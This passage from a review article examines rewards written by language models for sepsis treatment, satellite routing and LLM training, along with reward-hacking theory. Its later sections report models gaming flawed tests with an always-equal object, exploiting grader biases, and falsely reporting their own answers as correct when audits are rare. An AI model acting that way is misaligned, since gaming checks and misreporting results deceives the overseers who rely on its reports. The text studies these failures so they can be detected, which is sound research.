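Xu and colleagues blame the ±15 method's weaknesses partly on hindsight. A model given the outcome can find mistakes in the record of a patient who died and good decisions in a very similar record of a patient who lived. Survival also depends on how strong or ill the patient was, so a patient may survive poor care or die despite excellent care.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a lesson. Suppose two groups of patients have identical measurements, but one group looks worse at the bedside in ways that nobody records. Doctors give this group a high dose, and 60% die, although 80% would have died without it. The other group gets a low dose, and 10% die. If the model puts 5 points of its credit or blame on the dose each time, the averages are:

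| Dose | Calculation | Average credit |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 | −1 |
| Low | 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 | +4 |

The agent can't tell the groups apart, so it learns to give everyone the low dose, and more of the sicker patients die.

An ordinary reward of ±100 for the outcome has the same problem, so hindsight isn't the only cause. Choosing the decisive steps after seeing the outcome can add further errors. Xu and colleagues didn't test a judge that hadn't been told the outcome, which would have shown how much hindsight contributed.

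medR's reward code uses only information available at the time of each decision. The system still uses the outcomes to choose measurements and to rank the candidates.

### What past records can show

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), a study that did not involve language models, measured how much a patient's initial condition can distort a reward. The data covered 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea, and the agent had to choose drugs to prevent further strokes. Its reward depended mainly on disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

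With a reward that also penalised early worsening, the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002. Rhee then predicted each patient's disability from information that didn't include the treatment, and rewarded only the difference between the prediction and the result. Two invented patients show the effect:

| Patient | Predicted disability | Actual disability | Reward before correction | Reward after correction |
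|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild stroke | 1 | 2 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| Severe stroke | 5 | 4 | −0.67 | +0.17 |

The uncorrected reward ranks the first patient higher, although only the second did better than expected. After Rhee corrected both parts of the reward, the policy's advantage fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain. The correction may remove up to 27% of a real treatment effect, but even allowing for that, the advantage would be too small to matter to patients.

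medR subtracts the potential of the first state, which removes some of the initial difference between patients. But its survival score for choosing among candidates depends on uncorrected survival.

A separate problem with importance sampling is that small differences build up, because a patient's weight is a product over all decisions. If each decision is 10% more likely under the new policy than under the doctors' practice, the patient's weight after 72 decisions is 1.1⁷² ≈ 956, compared with about 0.0005 if each is 10% less likely.

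In Pei and colleagues' system, a language model proposes sepsis treatments and a separate numerical model chooses among them. When they tested it on the records of 500 patients, the weights were so uneven that they carried about as much information as 1.9 equally weighted patients. One patient had two-thirds of the total weight. The researchers' estimate also uses a model of outcomes, not just these weights, but they warn that it isn't a measured treatment effect or a change in mortality. In Rhee's study, the weights carried about as much information as 94 equally weighted patients, or 0.21% of those in the study.

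Xu and colleagues used importance sampling without such an outcome model and don't report this figure. They scored the policies using rewards generated by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, rather than survival. medR's reported 77.3% advantage over the doctors on sepsis is therefore a percentage of an AI-generated score, and adding a constant to that score would change the percentage. The policy trained on each of the eight rewards also scored far higher than the doctors, even with the ±100 reward that the researchers consider a failure. This is more likely because the measure favours trained policies in general than because all eight policies provide better care than intensive-care doctors.

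Past records can still help reject a reward. If a candidate gives more reward to patients who died than to similar patients who lived, it is probably flawed. But a good score on past records doesn't show that a policy would save lives.

### What the clinicians checked

Clinicians reviewed the measurements that the language model had selected and its reasons for selecting them. Xu and colleagues don't report that any clinician reviewed the reward code, and two of the three printed examples contain medical errors:

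| Measurement | Normal range in the code's own comments | Scores from the code |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium, for dialysis | 3.5 to 5.0 | 0.07 at 4.2, 1 at about 5.2, 0.25 at 6.0 |
| Carbon dioxide in the blood, for ventilation | 35 to 45 | 0.92 at 20, 0.52 at 40 |

The potassium error comes from a conversion. The code rescales every measurement to run from 0 to 1, and a comment gives the typical value of 4.2 as 0.42. On the stated range of 2.5 to 9.03, 4.2 should become 0.26. The reward therefore scores a potassium level of 6.0 higher than a normal one of 4.2. Dialysis lowers potassium, so this error directly affects the decision the agent is learning.

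The comment for carbon dioxide gives the normal range and then adds "lower better", and the code rewards lower levels. *Association between the time-varying arterial carbon dioxide pressure and 28-day mortality*, a study of ventilated patients with severe lung failure, linked both high and low levels to more deaths. *PaCO2 as a Possible Treatable Trait in Acute Respiratory Failure*, a 2026 review, cites similar evidence for levels that stay too low. These associations don't prove that low levels caused the deaths, but they don't support rewarding a level of 20 over one of 40.

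A subtler weakness of the sepsis reward is that it gives every patient the same ideal blood pressure of 75, so 65 and 85 earn equal scores. Vincent and Annoni argue that the target should depend on the patient. In one trial they describe, kidney function deteriorated sharply in 52% of patients with long-standing high blood pressure when doctors aimed for 65 to 70, compared with 39% when they aimed for 80 to 85.

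None of the three programs would run as printed, because each uses an undefined variable or function. The versions used in training must have been at least slightly different, and they may not have had the same medical errors.

### Routing data between satellites

Satellites in low orbit pass data from one to another until it reaches the right ground station. They move at about 7.6 kilometres per second, so the available links keep changing. Satellite routing is also a specialised field, but a simulator can measure within seconds how much data a policy delivers.

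Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo (2026), in *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks*, tested a system called LARGE on a simulated network of 140 satellites. Each satellite is an agent that decides which neighbour should receive a packet next. Three language-model agents design the reward:

- The Reward Design Agent proposes a reward in words and formulas.
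- The Code Generator Agent turns the proposal into Python, or sends it back with a list of the variables that the simulator can't supply.
- The Metrics Interpreter Agent turns the results of training into the next prompt.

The first prompt describes the routing problem and the goal but leaves out the simulator's variables, so that they don't limit the first idea. Later prompts point out weak results, repeat the goal and state whether the latest reward did better or worse than the previous one. No human gives feedback between rounds.

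The task metric is goodput, the amount of data that reaches its destination per second. The agents train on each candidate reward function for only 0.2 seconds of network time, which still produces about 70,000 individual rewards. The search stops when a candidate achieves higher goodput than the simulator's expert-written reward. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached this point by the third round.

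Casas and colleagues then trained new agents on the selected rewards for a full second and tested them for 12 seconds without further learning. These are the averages over ten runs, with the standard deviation for goodput:

| Reward | Goodput (Mbps) | Delay (ms) | Hops compared with shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 1,452 ± 132 | 85.7 | 1.46 |
| LARGE with GPT-5.4 | 1,324 ± 237 | 88.4 | 1.57 |
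| LARGE with Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,410 ± 133 | 85.1 | 1.49 |

Routing trained with the Opus reward delivered 2.9% less data than routing trained with the expert reward, a difference well within the variation between runs. Routing trained with the GPT reward delivered 8.8% less, although it had the highest goodput at most checkpoints during the one-second training. During training, both generated rewards also beat the second baseline, which sends every packet along the shortest route.

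Both rewards beat the experts' rewards in the search, but neither did in the longer test. One reason may be that the search barely tested how the agents cope with changing links, since a satellite moves only about 1.5 kilometres in 0.2 seconds. The stopping rule also favours lucky results because it accepts the first candidate that scores above the target.

Opus's reward was more elaborate than the experts'. It ranked neighbouring satellites by data rate and by progress per unit of time, and it penalised every hop as well as sending packets back and forth. The reward clearly reflected a lot of knowledge about routing, but the extra detail didn't increase the amount of data delivered.

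Casas and colleagues describe the process as free of manual reward engineering, but the experts' reward set the target for the search. In a network without an expert reward, someone would have to decide how much goodput is enough.

### Missing knowledge and missing feedback

The language model that wrote medR's ventilation reward had the relevant medical information, since it gave the normal range for carbon dioxide in a comment. The mistake was in the code, and no later step was likely to reveal it. In the satellite system, a comparable mistake would probably have reduced the amount of data delivered, and the next prompt would have shown the drop.

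A clinician who read the code could have corrected the carbon dioxide score. The potassium error is harder to spot because the target is a rescaled number, but hand-made examples like those suggested for the centrifuge program would expose it.

Reading the code can't show whether the dose penalty is the right size. If it is too low, the policy may give harmful amounts of a drug, and if it is too high, the policy may withhold treatment that would have saved a life. More expertise helps only up to a point. The doctors who tested 546C88 were experts with a sound biological reason to expect a benefit, and it took a randomised trial to show the harm. Xu et al. and Pei et al. both write that their systems would need to be tested on new patients before any clinical use.

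Feedback doesn't replace expertise either. LARGE used only goodput to decide when to stop its search, and during training the agent using the GPT reward delivered more data by sending it over longer routes. An engineer has to decide whether the extra data justifies the longer routes.

A patient simulator would make testing as easy as it is for the satellite network, but it would be harder to build accurately. Engineers can write down how packets queue and travel, while a patient simulator has to predict how each person will respond to a dose, which is what the researchers are trying to find out. If they build it from the same hospital records, it will be least reliable for the treatments that doctors rarely gave.

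## Language models trained on rewards written by language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The policy is the language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the reward is usually sparse, meaning that the model receives only one score, after it finishes the response.

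Most of the studies below train models with GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same question. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, so a reward has an effect only when it differs between those answers.

### Three ways to score an answer

A fixed answer check compares the model's final answer with a known one. It suits maths problems with a single correct number, and people can write the check once and use it for every question.

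A generated scoring program is code that a language model writes, as in Eureka. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an AI agent that built 1,827 practice environments for training other agents. For each task, the agent wrote one function to solve it and another to verify the result, and the solution had to pass the verification. This requirement catches a verifier that rejects correct work, but not one that accepts everything.

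Some systems therefore combine code with a language model's judgement. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a generated program compares a database before and after the agent's work, and a judge model interprets the differences using generated criteria for success and failure. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) uses two kinds of AI judge to find faulty verifiers while the tasks are being built, then trains on the program's result alone. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also trains a model to build better tasks, rewarding it for the difficulty and correctness of each task.

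Many questions have no single right answer and no result that a program can inspect. For these, a language model can write a list of criteria for each question, known as a rubric, and a grader model decides which criteria an answer meets. The usual reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

A fixed answer check is the special case of a list with one criterion.

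### A search for rewards that improve reasoning

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) applied a Eureka-style search to maths in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems with 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions.

Three hand-written rewards stayed in place throughout. Two checked that the model put its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. The third was a fixed answer check, which gave 3 for a correct number, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2.5 for none, with some credit for near misses. The search looked for rewards to add to these:

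1. The language model Kimi K2 read 20 training questions with their answers and wrote ten reward functions in Python.
2. Automatic checks rejected code that imported forbidden modules, crashed or returned something other than a list of numbers.
3. Llama trained for 500 steps on each remaining reward plus the three fixed ones.
4. Kimi K2 received a ranking of all the rewards so far, with their scores, and wrote ten more.

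Five rounds produced 50 rewards in about 40 hours on one graphics card. The researchers then tried seven combinations of the better ones. These are some of the results:

| Rewards added to the three fixed ones | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 43.8% | 0.609 |
| Best single reward | 64.9% | 0.787 |
| Top three | 58.5% | 0.738 |
| Five, one from each round | 66.0% | 0.795 |
| Five chosen at random | 2.4% | 0.047 |

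The researchers ranked the rewards by F1, which they say balances correct answers against correct formatting. But they count each answer as correct, wrong or missing, so under their definitions F1 always equals 2a/(1 + a), where a is the accuracy. F1 therefore gives higher scores than accuracy but ranks the rewards in the same order.

The average F1 rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the last. Most rewards scored between 0.55 and 0.65, close to the baseline, so the large gain comes from a few rewards.

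The best single reward gives 3 if the reasoning has at least three lines, and less if it has fewer. It does not depend on the answer. A model could exploit it by padding, but lines beyond the third do not increase the reward, and once every response in a group has at least three lines, the reward no longer affects training. The trained model wrote about six lines on average, slightly more when its answer was right than when it was wrong.

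Three generated rewards ruined training, although each has a plausible purpose:

- One gave up to 5 for correct answers with very short reasoning. The model almost stopped reasoning and got 1,270 of the 1,319 questions wrong.
- One took away a point if the correct answer appeared in the reasoning, to stop the model from copying it. The model learned to avoid the correct number while reasoning and then guessed. Its accuracy was 5.5%.
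- One rewarded reasoning of 100 to 400 characters, which cut off the working on harder problems. Accuracy was 9.4%.

In the second of these failures, the reward still favors a correct answer over a clearly wrong guess. Ignoring formatting, a correct answer that also appears in the reasoning earns 3 − 1 = 2, while a clearly wrong guess earns −1.5 + 1 = −0.5. Training probably went wrong because keeping a number out of the reasoning is easier to learn than solving the problem. When all the answers in a group are wrong, whether they avoid the number may be the main source of differences in their rewards.

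The random combination included the reward for short reasoning, which explains most of its collapse. The collapse mainly shows that one bad reward can ruin a combination of five, although Ahmadi and colleagues take it as evidence that the ranked feedback produces the gain. A random set of five has a 28% chance of including at least one of the three failed rewards, so several random sets would have been a better comparison.

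### How much the test set could inflate the gain

The search used the 1,319 test questions to rank the rewards, guide Kimi K2, choose which rewards to combine, and compare the combinations. The final results come from the same questions, so the highest score probably includes some luck.

By a rough calculation, if all 50 rewards were equally good, the highest of their 50 scores would on average be about 5 percentage points too high. With this many questions and an accuracy near 65%, chance in which questions are in the test gives a score a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. When the researchers trained on the best combination with three random seeds, the results had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Combining these two sources of variation gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 points.

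The reported gain is 22 points, so selection of this kind could explain about a quarter of it. The two extra training runs, which nobody selected for their scores, reached 65.2% and 62.7%. Kimi K2 also never saw the test questions, so it couldn't write their answers into a reward. The calculation assumes that luck affects other rewards about as much as it does the best combination, and three runs are few to judge by. The baseline result comes from a single run.

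Small differences are less certain. The best combination beat the top five rewards by 0.9 points, and the researchers treat that order as unsettled. They could have avoided the problem by ranking the rewards on some of the training questions and using the test set once at the end.

It is less clear what the model learned. The main scores count an answer only if it appears between the required markers. When the researchers accepted a number anywhere in the response, the top-three combination's score rose from 58.5% to 67.7%, slightly above the best combination's 67.3%. They don't give this more lenient score for the baseline, so better formatting, rather than better arithmetic, could account for much of the 22-point gain. They also compare the result with five other small models but not with Llama before training.

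### Marking criteria for medical answers

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. GPT-4o wrote the grading criteria for the medical questions, and o3-mini wrote those for the science questions. Both worked from reference answers, which the researchers used as a substitute for an expert's guidance. GPT-4o-mini then graded Qwen's answers.

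In one of the study's examples, a patient's blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives a dose of 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table shows how the criteria apply to an answer that recommends the full 780 and gives no warning. The weights come from the study's weighted-sum method.

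| Criterion (shortened) | Label | Weight | Met by the dangerous answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | Essential | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation, then lowers the dose | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
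| Notes that the condition calls for caution | Optional | 0.3 | No |
| Does not mention the risks of rapid correction | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

The dangerous answer earns 2.6 out of 5.3, or 0.49. A good answer that warns of the risks earns only 0.83, because it fails the last criterion, which is a pitfall. The method gives every pitfall a positive weight because it assumes that each one describes good behaviour, such as avoiding misinformation, but this one describes a fault. If it described good behaviour instead, the dangerous answer would score 0.32 and the good one 1.

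A grader may have scored by the criterion's purpose and ignored its wording. This is more likely with the study's other method, in which the grader reads the whole list and gives a single score from 1 to 10. That method did better overall.

The researchers compared model-written criteria with doctors' criteria on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for which doctors wrote the marking criteria. They trained on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

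| What the grader received during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria, no reference answer used | 32.0% |
| Doctors' criteria | 34.8% |
| Model-written criteria, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

When the language model wrote criteria using reference answers, training on them worked about as well as training on the doctors' criteria. The 1.1-point difference is too small to show that the language model's criteria were better. When it wrote criteria without reference answers, the trained model's score fell by almost 4 points, so part of the medical knowledge came from those answers. GPT-4o-mini graded responses in both training and evaluation, so a model that had learned to exploit its grading mistakes would also have scored higher in the evaluation.

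### Cost, coverage and detail

The strongest argument for generated criteria is their lower cost. The medical training set has about 155,000 criteria, whereas doctors wrote about 48,000 for HealthBench. Few projects could pay experts to write a separate list for each of 20,000 questions.

Having a separate list for each question seems to matter. Gunjal and colleagues also tried one general list for all questions, with items such as "response is concise", and it did worse than the specific lists. In another test, using only the essential criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%, so the less important criteria were useful too. The lists also helped graders of every size recognise the better of two answers, and small graders gained the most.

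Removing the pitfalls did not change the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models are bad at writing pitfalls because writing them requires predicting which mistakes a model will make.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap between human and generated criteria. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers, and experts wrote criteria for each pair from the instruction alone. Grading systems that wrote their own criteria chose the better answer about 58% of the time. Human criteria raised accuracy by 27 percentage points, and using more computation on generated criteria didn't close the gap.

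The generated lists covered the requirements stated in the instruction but often missed the implied ones. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs places to rest even if nobody asks for them. The rewards for the robots that met their instructions while damaging things also left out implied requirements.

The two studies are compatible. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, in many of which the worse answer was longer or looked more polished, and their language models had no reference answers. They also measured choices between finished answers, not the effect of training. On medical questions, *RubricRAG* (2026) supports their finding, since language models without examples failed to reproduce the detailed clinical criteria that doctors wrote for HealthBench.

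### Meeting the criteria with worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains on such criteria for a long time. The medical and science criteria came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. One grader supplied the reward, and a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked its decisions.

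Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria that the grader newly marked as met were rejected by the whole panel. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical grader, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65%, so most of the apparent progress late in training consisted of grading errors. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker grader improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger grader kept its gain.

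A typical error was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. Graders also gave credit for things the answer only implied, or for being on the right topic.

The criteria caused a second problem, which a better grader didn't solve. The panel of three models compared medical answers from before and after training with the strong grader. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when the criteria were withheld. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

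The likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding faults. A list can name the facts an answer should contain, but not every false statement it might make. Longer answers met more criteria and also contained more errors. The doctors' criteria in HealthBench also favor including things, with 76.1% of the weight, so the imbalance isn't unique to criteria written by language models.

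The size of the reversal depends partly on the instructions. The panel's prompt for judging without criteria included instructions to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. This standard is sensible for medicine, but it penalizes the behavior that training had encouraged.

### What a model learns from flawed scoring

Several recent studies measured how models exploit a known flaw in their scoring. In most of these studies, people created the flaw on purpose, so the results don't show how often language models write flawed scoring.

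In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs and scored the programs with deliberately incomplete tests. One loophole was to return an object that compares as equal to anything, which passes any test that compares it with the right answer. By the end of training, a model with 14 billion parameters passed 86% of the incomplete tests. Its score on the complete tests had peaked at 49% and then fallen to 12%.

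The model's written reasoning changed during training. In one example, it first took the trick for a correct solution, then expressed doubt, and finally wrote that it wasn't solving the problem but that the tests would accept the answer. When the researchers closed some loopholes, the model moved to others. Training on the complete tests stopped the cheating, but it soon resumed when the researchers restored the flawed tests. Versions of the model that reasoned more about such loopholes also behaved worse in tests unrelated to programming.

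Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a grader artificial biases, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The trained model exploited the bias in six of eight runs. In the medical run with self-praise, the HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1, whereas training without the bias raised it to 47.4. The model started exploiting a bias sooner if the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. It never exploited two of the biases, probably because it hardly ever produced the favoured feature by chance.

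A flawed reward can also affect a real product by accident. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI applied the reward only when that personality was switched on, but the models came to use the words in other conversations too. So did GPT-5.5, whose training data included many examples containing them. OpenAI doesn't state whether a person or a model wrote the reward.

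Goblins are harmless, but models could pick up worse habits in the same way. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments with planted loopholes in which cheating spread to new tasks and to other models trained on the cheating model's outputs. In one experiment, a model graded its own answers and, when audits were rare, learned to report all of them as correct.

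Training may also make a model pay more attention to the grader in general. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders reward a certain programming style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Later versions of o3 followed the graders' supposed preference more than earlier ones did.

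The late version's honesty, such as whether it kept a promise or admitted failure, also depended much more on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded. A model like this would be a problem for generated criteria even if it never found a bug, because it would aim for whatever behaviour the criteria and the grader wrongly reward.

### When writer, grader and trained model share a blind spot

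One misunderstanding can affect both the criteria and the grading, as in the robot system ARCHIE, where GPT-4 wrote both the reward and the success test. If the trained model shares the misunderstanding, nothing in training will correct it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that rewards from AI judges inherit the judge's blind spots, and that a grader and the model it trains can end up with the same blind spots.

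Some direct evidence suggests that different graders make similar mistakes. In Mahmoud's study, GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was almost the same. A stronger grader therefore makes the shared mistakes less often but still makes them.

The three models on the panel may have shared some weaknesses. On a separate set of medical answers marked by experts, they individually scored between 79.7 and 80.9 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, and their unanimous verdict scored 80.5. Graders with different weaknesses can often correct one another, but combining these three brought no improvement. Disagreement among the experts, or the strict rule of unanimity, could also explain this. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, about the same as the panel, so some of the grading errors attributed to it may have been the panel's.

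Training with artificially biased graders had mixed effects on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers. After one run that rewarded self-praise, the model scored 23.7 for following instructions, compared with 33.3 after training without the bias. Its Arena-Hard score was higher, at 10.5 against 8.5, so someone who relied on that test would have picked the worse model. In the medical run, however, rewarding self-praise lowered the Arena-Hard score.

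Reference answers can supply knowledge that the writer lacks, and they helped in the HealthBench comparison. They help less with faults that a good answer doesn't contain, since the writer still has to predict those. A doctor reading the trained model's answers could notice a false statement that no criterion mentions. Neither Gunjal nor Mahmoud reports having doctors compare answers from before and after training, so the evidence on whether the medical answers got better or worse comes from language models.

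## Testing whether a generated reward matches the intention

A person can check a reward function before any agent trains on it, for example by ranking a few behaviours and seeing whether the function ranks them the same way. The check covers only the behaviours the person included. A theorem from 2022 shows why passing such a check can't prove that a reward is safe.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compared a proxy with a true reward, which captures everything a person wants. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

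J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′).

A proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable if no switch from one policy to another raises the proxy return while lowering the true return.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. The last two columns show proxies that leave out one room or two:

| What the robot cleans | True reward | Proxy: attic and bedroom | Proxy: attic only |
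|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Everything | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it wrongly ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. The two-room proxy ignores the kitchen but never reverses the true ranking of any two sets of cleaned rooms. An omission is harmless here if the omitted rooms are together worth no more than any single room the proxy counts. Several small omissions can therefore be harmful together.

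Even the two-room proxy becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Suppose it cleans everything with probability 5/12 and otherwise does nothing. Its expected true reward is 3 × 5/12 = 1.25, and its expected proxy reward is 2 × 5/12 ≈ 0.83. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both, which is a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than the random policy earns.

The robot has to clean everything a third of the time to match the true reward for cleaning just the attic, and half the time to match the proxy reward. At any probability in between, the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all stochastic policies (those that can choose at random), two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same return. Considering only policies that are nearly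 optimal under the proxy, or nearly free of randomness, doesn't avoid the problem.

The result doesn't hold for a finite set of policies, such as the eight fixed choices of rooms. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues showed that a proxy can differ from the true reward in a non-trivial way and still be unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding a condition on how varied the policies are. With only two policies of different value, for instance, any proxy that distinguishes them either agrees with the true reward or reverses it. The theorem also doesn't help find an unhackable proxy without knowing the true reward.

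A reward function can be hackable without an agent ever hacking it. The definition used by Skalse and colleagues counts even tiny losses and policies that training would never reach. They cite an experiment with hand-made proxies in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings. Almost every reward function in practical use is hackable by this definition, whoever wrote it, so a useful test looks for serious reversals that training could plausibly find.

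Another option is to limit what training can change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) recommends penalising a policy for visiting different situations from those a reference policy visits. The usual penalty compares only the actions the two policies choose.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer wrote the function with certain situations in mind, so it provides little evidence about what they want in other situations.

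Their model assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the training environment:

P(written reward | intention) ∝ e^(β × V),

where V is how good the resulting training behaviour is, judged by the intention. The number β expresses how skilled the designer is. The agent combines this formula with its initial beliefs about possible intentions, using Bayes' rule.

In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The training map has no lava, and the designer forgets that lava exists. The robot then has to cross a map with lava on it. Suppose that the target is worth 20 and each step costs 1 (the numbers are invented):

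| Route | Value if lava is harmless | Value if each lava square costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight: 5 steps, 2 of them on lava | 15 | −85 |
| Around the lava: 9 steps | 11 | 11 |

A robot that follows the written reward literally goes straight across. Under inverse reward design, the robot takes into account that both intentions would have led to the same behaviour on the training map, so the written reward can't show which one is right.

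Uncertainty alone may not change the route. If the robot gives the harmful-lava intention a probability of 1%, the straight route is worth 0.99 × 15 − 0.01 × 85 = 14 on average, which is still more than the 11 for going around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst of a sample of plausible intentions. The worst case is −85 for the straight route and 11 for going around, so the robot goes around.

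In the simulations, lava covered about 5% of the test maps, and this method greatly reduced how often the robot entered it. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw each square as 50 numbers. The method still worked well when the designer's reward used those numbers directly, but less well when a classifier had first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The training behaviour then depended on the labels, so the robot had more difficulty using the 50 numbers to find rewards that matched this behaviour and working out how uncertain those rewards were.

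A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The method also works only if its set of possible intentions includes something close to the right one.

### When the author is a language model

Inferring the intention from a reward depends on the author having chosen a reward that works in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes this choice as approximately solving the reward design problem that Singh and colleagues set out. Eureka does choose rewards by training with them, but it compares the results on a task metric, so the winning reward is evidence about the metric. If a reward wins because it makes a humanoid run fast, that doesn't show that the user is happy with the duck walk it produces.

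The inference is weaker for a reward that a language model writes in one draft, because nobody has checked that the reward works even in familiar situations. A reversed sign can make it fail in those situations too. A low β would account for this, but the agent would then learn little from the reward, and planning for the worst case could make it avoid almost everything.

The formula also treats large mistakes as less likely than small ones, and it doesn't allow for systematic errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors and studies with human designers to later work. Language models do make systematic errors. For example, the lists of criteria for grading answers repeatedly left out implied requirements.

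It is also harder to tell which situations a reward written by a language model was meant to cover. Engineers can record the simulator settings used in the search and treat anything outside them as unknown. This would identify unfamiliar situations, but it would not reveal a requirement that was missing from the start.

### Ranking example behaviours

Comparing a crashed car with a parked one, as Knox and his co-authors did, is a ranking test with two examples. They also tested how much risk a reward tolerates. In a worked example from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a completed trip earns 10, staying parked earns −5 and crashing halfway earns −10. The order is right, but a gamble with a 25% chance of success is worth

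0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−10) = −5,

the same as staying parked. Under this reward, a car should set out even if it expects to crash on almost three trips in four. On a 10-kilometre route, that is one crash every 8.3 kilometres. Knox compares such figures with the crash rates of human drivers.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the ranking test into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some behaviours, and a program ranks them again by their return. The score is

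(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings and Q is the number in opposite orders. X counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y those that tie only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 a complete reversal.

Their example has four outcomes, one of which is a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash:

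| Outcome | Expected return | Rank by return | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Five of the six pairs agree, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The table also shows that a crash penalty above 90 would fix the reward. The gamble would then be worth less than staying parked, and the score would rise to 1.

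Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the score, which is useful because generated rewards can vary widely in scale. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, if the behaviours being compared start under the same conditions.

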